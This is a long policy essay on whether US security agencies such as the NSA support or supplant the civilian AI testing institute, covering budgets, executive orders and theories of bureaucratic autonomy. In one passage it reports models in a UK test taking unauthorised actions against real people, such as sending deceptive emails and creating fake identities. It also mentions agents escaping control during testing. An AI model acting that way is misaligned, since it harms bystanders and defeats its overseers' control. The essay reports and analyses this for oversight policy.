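# National security agencies as patrons of civilian AI evaluation bodies

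## The evaluation bodies, the security agencies and what patronage means

A civilian AI evaluation body is a government unit, outside the military and the intelligence services, that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose. The US unit is in the Commerce Department. In November 2026 it had about $10 million a year, no permanent director and no current public reports (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). By then, security officials had taken on more of the government's dealings with AI models. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as unusually capable at hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In October, President Trump chose the director of national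 intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

A small evaluator may benefit from ties to security agencies. The agencies have classified knowledge and secure computers, and a government may hesitate to close an office they rely on. They also work in secret, and they care about some dangers far more than others.

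The US institute's $10 million is its yearly funding from Congress. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, puts the year's total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The difference affects comparisons with the UK's AI Security Institute. The Associated Press puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer gives the British institute "almost six times" the funding and more than three times the staff. The two ratios are consistent if Transformer counted from $15 million, since both then imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million. A House bill pending in July would have raised the American figure to $20 million.

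Transformer describes the staff as among the strongest technical people in Washington, with Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, as head of AI safety. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that the team is short of staff and computing power.

### What an evaluation is

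In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score what it does. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, they might give it a program with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes working code to exploit it. Scoring is harder for agents, models that plan and carry out long chains of actions on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only that the booking went through, so a tester who does not read the whole sequence of steps can miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said there is not yet a standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

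Testers also need access to models without their full safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block some answers, so a refusal reveals little about what a model could do for someone who got round these safeguards. Companies therefore often give the US institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies take part voluntarily, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month.

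The main argument for testing before release is that it gives officials time to act. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back Mythos, a model it described as far ahead of others in cybersecurity, and Gold reported alarm among governments, banks and utilities. If officials learn of such abilities while only the developer and a few chosen organisations have the model, they can get weaknesses patched before attackers have the same tool. The June order follows this reasoning and lets a developer give the government up to 30 days with a qualifying model before other trusted partners receive it.

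The order also rules out any licence or permit, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release. The government does have other powers, and the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic that same June (Financial Express, 2026). Early warning seems to matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their trained parameters and nobody can recall them afterwards. Yet the White House told developers in August that the testing programme does not cover such models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

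### Names and place in government

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI's summary of the announcement, the department made the institute the AI industry's main point of contact in government and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Trump's AI Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks. NIST lists national security evaluations among them, along with security research, analysis of global AI competition and voluntary standards.

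The third name came with a change in official vocabulary. In autumn 2026 Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he later announced that he was banning the older term, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). NIST's general web page on AI, online since 2017 and last modified on 30 September 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than people, but federal documents now use the phrase for ordinary AI systems. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October, described in National Law Review's *The Implications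 of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, uses "SI" in this way.

Little changed apart from the institute's name. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both versions put the institute in charge of unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The May 2026 agreements with companies also allow tests in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part. But the June order assigns the classified benchmark that sets the threshold for special treatment to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. Commerce, through NIST's director, is among the offices they consult. The director, Arvind Raman, has also been acting head of the institute since July, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as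 CAISI Director*.

### Who wants the results

The NSA wants access to the models as well as their scores. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency was seeking "access to all the models", and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, described it as taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. ExecutiveGov lists possible forms of access, including a service hosted by the company, a copy inside a government-controlled environment, or use in testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not confirm that any developer had yet given the NSA access to an unreleased model. The NSA is both a tester and a prospective user of the same product. If a model is very good at breaking into networks, that is a warning for both the Commerce Department and the NSA, but the NSA might also use the model as a tool.

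The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. A separate national security directive of June 2026 told defence and intelligence agencies to give their personnel the most capable models quickly and to avoid relying on a single supplier, ExecutiveGov reported. A military buyer with those instructions has reason to want tests to show whether a model works reliably on military jobs and whether an adversary could turn it against the United States.

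Homeland Security is involved through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA* explains that the agency protects federal civilian networks and coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure. CISA needs to know which weaknesses a new model can find, early enough for the owners of the software to fix them. The June order also directs it to help defenders get capable models, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

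The Energy Department is easy to overlook because the order's section on testing does not name it. Some of its national laboratories design American nuclear weapons, so its scientists, unlike most evaluators, can tell whether a model's answer about such a weapon is correct. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer.

White House officials are a separate group with their own interests. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*, the National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created in 2021, is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. CISA will have a use for test results whoever is president, but an adviser serves one president and has to weigh that president's other aims, including good relations with the AI companies. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech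 Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that Sean Cairncross, who held the post until November 2026, carried out the June order and at times clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to oversee models without burdensome rules.

Cairncross was also involved in running the institute. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, wrote in October that six months earlier Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to co-manage it. Three of the institute's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All the sources were anonymous, so the details are uncertain, but both accounts describe a move towards having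 the institute's officials report to the White House. Cairncross was no longer in his job within weeks of the Associated Press report.

The two groups are not fully separate. Cairncross's successor, Kirsten Davies, came straight from the Pentagon, where she was chief information officer, and MeriTalk could not establish whether she would also keep that post. Clayton both oversees the intelligence agencies and leads the president's AI force.

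### Patronage and its five kinds

Patronage is continuing support that an organisation receives from a more powerful body and comes to depend on. An evaluator can receive five kinds: money, expertise together with secure facilities, tasks, a legal mandate, and political defence. These can come from different bodies.

Money is the plainest kind of patronage. According to Transformer, Congress appropriates part of the US institute's $15 million and a general federal fund lends the rest, so none of it comes from a security agency.

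The agencies have the most to offer in expertise and secure facilities. Somebody must judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is right, and the people who know may be allowed to discuss it only in a guarded room on approved computers. The US institute draws on such people through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that it chairs. Tasks from the agencies matter because an evaluation body that regularly answers questions for people who act on the answers can point to that work when its budget is reviewed.

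A legal mandate is a duty or power established by a statute or presidential order. The US institute's mandate is weak. Transformer points out that no statute sets out its responsibilities and that neither federal officials nor AI companies are obliged to listen to it. Political defence means that somebody powerful objects when others try to cut the evaluator's budget, dismiss its director or close it. This is the hardest kind of patronage to observe, because the objections are often made in private and successful ones leave little evidence.

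A security agency can give an evaluation body expertise, facilities and a steady flow of tasks without defending it politically. In an invented example, a country's trade ministry opens a ten-person Model Testing Office. The intelligence service lends it four specialists and a secure room and sends it questions every month. The ministry pays for everything else, and there is no law about the office. When a new minister decides to close the office, the intelligence service takes back its specialists, starts answering its own questions and does not protest. Nobody else defends the office either.

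A patron differs from a customer because the evaluator depends on it. A customer wants a result and can go elsewhere, and the evaluator survives if it does. The General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, looks like a customer of the US institute. NIST has announced an agreement between the two on evaluating AI for federal procurement. Partners each contribute something and gain something, as the US and UK institutes may do under their memorandum on sharing research and model testing. An owner can appoint the evaluator's director, set its priorities and rename it. The Commerce Department owns the US institute, though White House officials have lately behaved like part-owners.

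By this standard the NSA is not obviously the institute's patron. It supplies neither the budget nor a legal mandate, so it would count as a patron only if it provided tasks, expertise or protection. An evaluator can also come to depend on the firms it tests, as well as on the agencies that read its results. The institute cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

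### Three positions

One view is that a civilian evaluator should seek the security agencies' support but stay in a civilian department. Another is that the agencies should do the testing themselves, since they already have the secrets and the secure computers. The June order partly does this for hacking, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the institute to another department, such as Energy, War or State. A third view is that the evaluator should stay independent of the agencies, even if that means less access or a smaller budget.

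Much of the disagreement is about whether patronage protects an evaluation body. Supporters expect an office that generals and intelligence chiefs rely on to survive a hostile White House or a budget cut. Sceptics answer that an agency may want the results and care very little who produces them. People also disagree about whether tests should be published. Secret tests can use dangerous material that no public test could contain, but outsiders cannot check or repeat them. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions about model safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". He also objected that the administration's national security framing overshadows AI's risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, which an intelligence service has little reason to ask a tester about.

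## The case for seeking support from security agencies

The argument for seeking the agencies' support is that a small civilian office is easy to cut, while security agencies have large budgets and allies in both parties. The agencies need the trust of AI developers, access to unreleased models and skill at measurement, which the office has and they could not easily get elsewhere. They will therefore defend the office if somebody tries to cut it. Supporters can add that security work need not be the office's only work. If testing models for hacking skills keeps it open, the office can also write standards and study other risks.

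### A weak office with strong friends

The US institute has been easy to cut from the start. It grew out of an executive order that Trump aimed to repeal, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about its future soon after the 2024 election. No statute defines the institute's job, so an administration can change it without a vote in Congress. The White House can also remove the institute's head quickly. In April 2026, White House officials asked a new director to resign within days of his taking over, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

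Security agencies have a much stronger position. Ellison (1995) argues in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* that the Defense Department will always draw more public support than the General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, because national defence is a more visible public value than checking whether programmes work. The comparison suits the institute, which is also an office that checks things. Trump described the military as "among the most trusted institutions in American life" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his June directive on military and intelligence uses of AI.

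Security arguments also help testing win support across party lines. In October 2026 the senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing. They pointed to the growing cyber threat from frontier models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They would probably have been less likely to agree on a letter about biased hiring software.

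But standing varies from agency to agency, and an agency can lose it. CISA has worked with the institute since 2024, yet the White House left it out of its new AI task force. Geller (2026) reported this in November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, along with experts' warnings that CISA's absence could hurt the group's dealings with critical infrastructure operators. An agency that cannot secure its own place in such a group is unlikely to win much for anyone else, so an evaluator that seeks protection has reason to look for several patrons.

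### What Biden asked of the institute

Biden gave the institute a role alongside the security agencies on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made it the government's main point of contact with private AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly what a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, the tests would also cover risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk.

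The full text, available online from the American Presidency Project, gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. Testers would check whether a model could help with hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. They would then give their findings, and any remedies to apply before release, to the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developer. The institute also had to report to the president every year.

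Biden gave any agency that ran or paid for AI safety tests 30 days to share the results with the institute, within the limits of secrecy law. If an agency such as the NSA decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, it would normally warn the developer through the institute, which was part of the Commerce Department.

In the same section, however, Biden told other agencies to build tests of their own:

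| Body | Task under NSM-25 | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| US institute | Seek voluntary, unclassified tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days |
| NSA | Build rapid classified tests of how far models could help attackers break into computers | 120 days |
| Energy Department | Build rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk, some of them classified | 120 days |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 days |

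The Energy Department's task included providing facilities for classified tests, along with legal and technical means of moving companies' models into them securely. Every agency could still test a model before its release when deciding whether to buy it. The institute had no part in judging whether a model was fit for national security use.

Biden gave the institute a central role but also directed two of its most likely patrons to acquire the capabilities they would need to work without it. All the deadlines fell after he left office, and Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

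### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed the memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first participants as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA, and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department also brought in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

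NIST said the subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each member was to contribute expertise, equipment and other resources. Together they would design new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful.

Much of the scientific expertise came from ten national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists them as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are the nuclear weapons laboratories, and a civilian office could hardly hire their scientists away.

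The laboratories also had a reason to join the taskforce. When PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest laboratory, announced that it was joining, it named as its representatives Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI, and Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist. Baweja described the taskforce as an opportunity for AI safety experts to evaluate models before companies deploy them. The institute was offering the laboratory early access to commercial models, which fits the claim that the agencies need the institute's access.

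NIST reported that by May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, so the group kept growing after the change of president. That growth shows continued interest in the work, but not how much any member would give up to keep the institute in charge of it.

### How a joint evaluation works

NIST announced three agreements on 5 May 2026, which brought the number of participating developers to five, counting earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST soon removed the announcement because White House officials told it to. The announcement gave terms but no procedure, though the terms are enough to work out roughly how a joint test of hacking ability would run.

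The developer first gives the institute an unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The institute's staff test it on unclassified hacking tasks, and specialists from other agencies may take part. An NSA expert might notice, for instance, that the model has come up with a technique that skilled foreign hackers use. If a task would itself reveal a secret, the agreements allow the testers to do that part of the work in a classified setting.

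Evaluators from other agencies report their findings through TRAINS. The developer receives information it can use to improve the model or its safeguards, and NIST describes such improvements as voluntary. The agreements also provide for tests after release, when users may have found uses that nobody tried in advance.

The developer gets checks that it could not carry out alone, since a private company cannot look up classified weapons data to check its model's answers. It also deals with one office instead of ten. The security agencies see new models before the public does, in versions that refuse fewer requests. The institute gains expert labour and secure rooms that it could hardly afford, along with readers who can use its results.

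This exchange depends on the developer's willingness to hand over a valuable, unreleased product with its protections off. Some companies may hesitate to give it directly to an intelligence service that is also a prospective user, and a standards office looks less threatening. Hindustan Times cites analysts who expected companies to worry that national security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. In March 2026, the institute also partnered with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

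### Would the agencies defend it?

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) compares three American departments in the early twentieth century to explain why some government offices can resist politicians while others cannot. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to make new policy largely on their own initiative, but the Interior Department did not. Carpenter attributes this difference to reputation. Middle-level officials in the two successful departments convinced diverse coalitions that they provided unique services well, and those coalitions made it hard for politicians to ignore them.

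TRAINS looks like a good start by Carpenter's account, because it brings the institute's technical staff into regular contact with their counterparts elsewhere, and he considers such middle-level ties important. But he also requires the service to be unique and the coalition to be diverse. A dozen security offices are not very diverse, since most of them answer to the same president and a single order can change what they all want. The institute would be safer if losing it also mattered to banks, software companies, university researchers and members of Congress.

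The departments in Carpenter's story had public followings too. American Affairs describes how agencies of the period built networks of local offices and did visible work across the country. Ellison gives a more recent example, in which a wave of public support helped reverse the Reagan administration's cuts to the Environmental Protection Agency's budget and staff. People outside government cannot give that kind of support to tests they have never heard of.

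The political scientist Samuel Kernell disputes part of Carpenter's history, according to adambrown.info's *Carpenter*, a set of reading notes on the book. Carpenter treats the closing of small rural post offices as evidence of the Post Office's independence, because the closures hurt the governing party's own appointees. Kernell thinks Congress wanted the closures and used the department to hide its own part in them. If he is right, an agency can seem protected by its reputation when it is only doing what somebody powerful wants at the time. Similarly, an AI evaluator with security patrons may flourish only while those patrons want the same things as the White House.

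James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, thinks that agencies want autonomy more than money or staff. In a passage that Ellison quotes, Wilson describes highly autonomous agencies as having "few or no bureaucratic rivals" and few political constraints. They often turn down work that does not suit them. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because undercover work among criminals invited corruption and scandal. The policy consultant who writes as davekasten notes in a review of Wilson's *Bureaucracy* that the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

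This lends some unexpected support to the case for patronage. An intelligence service may not want to reassure company lawyers or write voluntary standards, but if it needs the results of that work, it has a reason to keep a civilian office doing it. The review also suggests that when a new kind of threat appears (one of its examples is superintelligent computer programs), governments might do better to create agencies that want the job than to force it on agencies that don't.

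Wilson's account is much less encouraging where the agency regards the task as its own. Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computers is close to the centre of the NSA's work, so it would be odd for the NSA to rely for long on a small office in the Commerce Department to assess how good a model is at hacking. Chemical and biological risks may be different, because the knowledge is spread over health agencies, laboratories and the military, and no single agency can easily claim the whole subject. Patronage seems most likely to last on subjects like these, where an agency needs an answer but does not see finding it as its own job.

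Agencies can also take work from each other by changing what people think the work is about. Ellison recounts how the Army Corps of Engineers took over a Kings River project, clearly meant to irrigate farms, by showing that it would also control floods. Another agency could take over AI testing in the same way if officials come to see the danger of a new model as mostly hacking. A treaty or statute can give an agency some protection against this, but the institute has neither to rely on. The American section of the U.S.-Mexico boundary and water commission fought off a takeover by citing its duties under a 1944 treaty.

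An agency that needs the institute will not necessarily defend it. Doing so uses up goodwill that the agency may want for its own budget, and with more than ten agencies in TRAINS, each can hope that another will speak first. The problem is worse when the threat comes from the White House, because the heads of the security agencies work for the president. In that case, an agency will object only if losing the institute would hurt it enough to justify an argument with the president.

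Protection would probably have a drawback as well. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon) divides autonomy into the ability to form one's own goals and the capacity to act on them. Secure computers and borrowed experts add to the institute's capacity, but it may not keep its own goals, because an office that depends on a few clients finds it hard to refuse them. Ellison cites the political scientist Francis Rourke's warning that such clients can in time acquire a veto over many of an agency's major decisions.

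### When a patron can build its own tests

How much the agencies would lose if the institute closed depends mostly on whether they could replace what it gives them. Suppose the rest of the argument is true, so that the institute is weak, the NSA is strong, and the NSA badly needs to know what new models can do. If the NSA can find this out for itself, it loses little when the institute closes, and it might inherit the institute's staff and contacts with developers. The NSA would then be a competitor with no reason to save the institute, even if it was not hostile to it.

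To replace the institute, an agency would need people who know the threat, secure facilities, good tests and the models. Several security agencies already have the people and the facilities, and they can buy help with the tests. In early 2026, the Department of War and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought proposals for their own testing system, in a project called Mystic Depot. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, they wanted software that could connect to different companies' models, test them (including with agent tests and simulated attacks) and write up the results. The tests would range from unclassified to top secret, and bids were due by 24 March.

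Mystic Depot mainly tests whether a model is good at military and intelligence jobs, which is the kind of testing that Biden had left to the agencies anyway. It isn't meant for checking the dangers of unreleased models, but the two kinds of testing use much of the same infrastructure. A system that can measure how well a model performs a secret cyber task for an American analyst can also help measure what the model might do for an enemy.

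Models are harder to get, and access to them has been the institute's clearest advantage. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. But the agencies depend on the companies, and the institute matters only as long as it is the best route to them. Nguyen also counts the United States among the technology's largest customers, and a large customer can ask for access directly. The NSA tried to do this in its talks with developers in August 2026.

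Supporters of the institute can fairly reply that testing takes skill as well as a model and a testing system. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Telling these apart takes practice, which the institute has gained from its 40-odd evaluations. Hindustan Times reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the institute's technical skill and its relationships with the leading companies. An agency starting from scratch would need time to match that record, though it could do so faster by hiring the institute's evaluators.

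Trump's June 2026 order made the question practical. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the NSA's director both helps to set the order's secret standard and decides which models meet it. The Wall Street Journal reported that some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. The same report names OpenAI among the companies pressing the administration to preserve the institute's power. It does not mention any security agency doing so, though an agency's objections might well have stayed private.

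## The case for giving the testing to security agencies themselves

Some people would give the Commerce Department little or no part in national security testing, since the security agencies can build their own tests. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access to advanced models, according to Machine Brief's *White House's AI Plan*, which summarizes a Washington Post report. Himes only partly shares this view, since he also thought Commerce should have a say. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 goes further toward it, at least for hacking.

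### Why the testers might need secrets

To judge how dangerous an AI model is, a tester needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can already do. Devin Lynch, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, told Cybersecurity Dive that assessments of a model's abilities are "only as good as the threat models behind them". The NSA builds its threat models partly by spying on foreign hackers, and it can't share most of what it learns.

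Suppose a new model works out how to break into the control system of a water plant. A civilian tester can confirm that the attack works. An NSA analyst might also know how much it would help a foreign service. The attack is much more dangerous if that service has tried to enter the system for a year and failed than if it got in long ago by an easier route, but the test result is the same in both cases.

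Supporters also worry about what adversaries could learn from a public test. A list of tasks shows which targets and techniques concern the government. A published score could help a foreign service choose which model to steal, and a published threshold would let a developer tune a model to land just under it. Developers also train models on text from the internet, so a model may have already seen a public test's questions and could score well from memory.

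The agencies' cleared staff and secure computers could also help prevent theft. An unreleased model with its safeguards removed is worth stealing, and so are the results of testing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. If that is right, it is a reason to keep the material with the agencies best at guarding secrets.

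The last argument is that testing a very capable model now creates security work as well as measuring the model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes Mythos as able to find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so that they could start patching. A good test of such a model produces a list of real weaknesses in software in current use. Somebody has to check them, warn the software's makers, decide which to fix first and watch for attackers who have found the same ones, and standards offices do not normally do this work.

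Tests can also affect people outside them. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access, with important cyber-safety filters switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on the software site GitHub, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Running the tests on an isolated military computer would have prevented this, though a civilian office can isolate a computer too. The UK institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

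### What the June order does

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and CISA (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security). According to the Federal Register text, they had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it.

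The process has three voluntary steps for a developer. It can ask the government whether a model under development will qualify. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government also choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, so the public might get the model later still. Several news reports described the 30 days as running up to the public release.

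An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before a planned ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Breaking Defense reported that David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period, saying companies could comply without delaying their releases. For the testers it was a large concession, since they lost two-thirds of their time with the model.

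The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company that declines the program still "can't decline the label." The NSA applies the label using a benchmark that the company may never see, because officials share the assessments only "as appropriate".

NIST only advises the three bodies while they design the benchmark and the voluntary arrangement. For a particular model, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and other War Department representatives. Commerce is not on that list, and the order does not mention the US institute.

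The institute could still do some of the work if the agencies invited it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order leaves unclear who should carry out technical jobs such as developing the benchmark, and that it relies on existing budgets. NSA officials have 60 days and no new money, so they might well ask the institute for help because it has already run 40 evaluations.

### NSPM-11 and the AI Security Center

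Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It is mostly about the AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves. It gives the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, acting for the Secretary of War, 120 days (until 3 October 2026) to submit standard methods for testing such systems. The methods may be classified, and the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review them before any publication. Trump also asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses of AI.

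Two paragraphs of NSPM-11 cover much of the subject of threats from AI, though no section is devoted to it. Under one, the director of national intelligence is to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department is to plan how to share the findings with allies. The other is about protecting American models from theft and from "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Under it, the Secretaries of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA (acting through its AI Security Center) are to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and joint red-teaming.

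These partnerships give the NSA its own access to the developers. Trump's NSPM-11 does not mention Commerce or NIST, even among its addressees. It also cancelled Biden's NSM-25.

| Question | NSM-25, October 2024 | June 2026 order and NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the companies' main contact for testing? | The US institute | No single office |
| Who tests unreleased models for hacking ability? | The institute, with separate classified tests by the NSA | The Treasury, NSA and CISA design the process; the NSA's director decides which models qualify |
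| Who covers biological and chemical risks before release? | The institute, with Energy and Homeland Security on classified tests | No body named |
| Who sets test methods for systems the agencies use? | The security agencies | The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence |

Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations disagree about how much changed. Nguyen, the former NSA official, writes that Biden sent frontier testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump's approach "brings testing in-house". His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies. They may both be right, because they are describing different tests. The agencies kept the job of testing models for their own use, which Biden had left with them, but the institute lost its presidential mandate to test unreleased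 models for danger. The June order gave the NSA the central role in testing for hacking.

The agencies have continued to work with the institute, however. On 16 October 2026 the institute, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (apparently the renamed AI Security Center) published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape control during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the institute developed the document with the other two and drew on its experience of testing frontier models securely. The NSA evidently still found the institute's experience useful four months after the order.

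### How far the programme has got

On 27 August, Kosiba spoke of wanting access to all the models. The NSA was by then in extensive talks with leading developers, but DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the voluntary programme was fully operating or had received any models.

The government had reviewed some models before the programme existed. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists three cases from the summer. In June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. It also worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Companies were therefore already cooperating, but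 these cases are little evidence of how well the new process works.

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some of the contents leaked after officials went through the document with companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials from several offices, rather than a single agency, would review the models, which would be held in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

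If those accounts are accurate, the NSA has the decisive vote on which models qualify but does not run the whole review. The same sources said officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing so late makes the tests more realistic, because the model will hardly change afterwards, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how many models, if any, have gone through it. Meanwhile, the White House began to rely on private auditors for part of the job. Under a separate voluntary accord, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*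 (2026).

### Which tests need secrets?

Some tests need much more secrecy than others. The need is greatest when the correct answer is itself secret, as with the design of nuclear weapons, or when the test runs on a copy of a military network.

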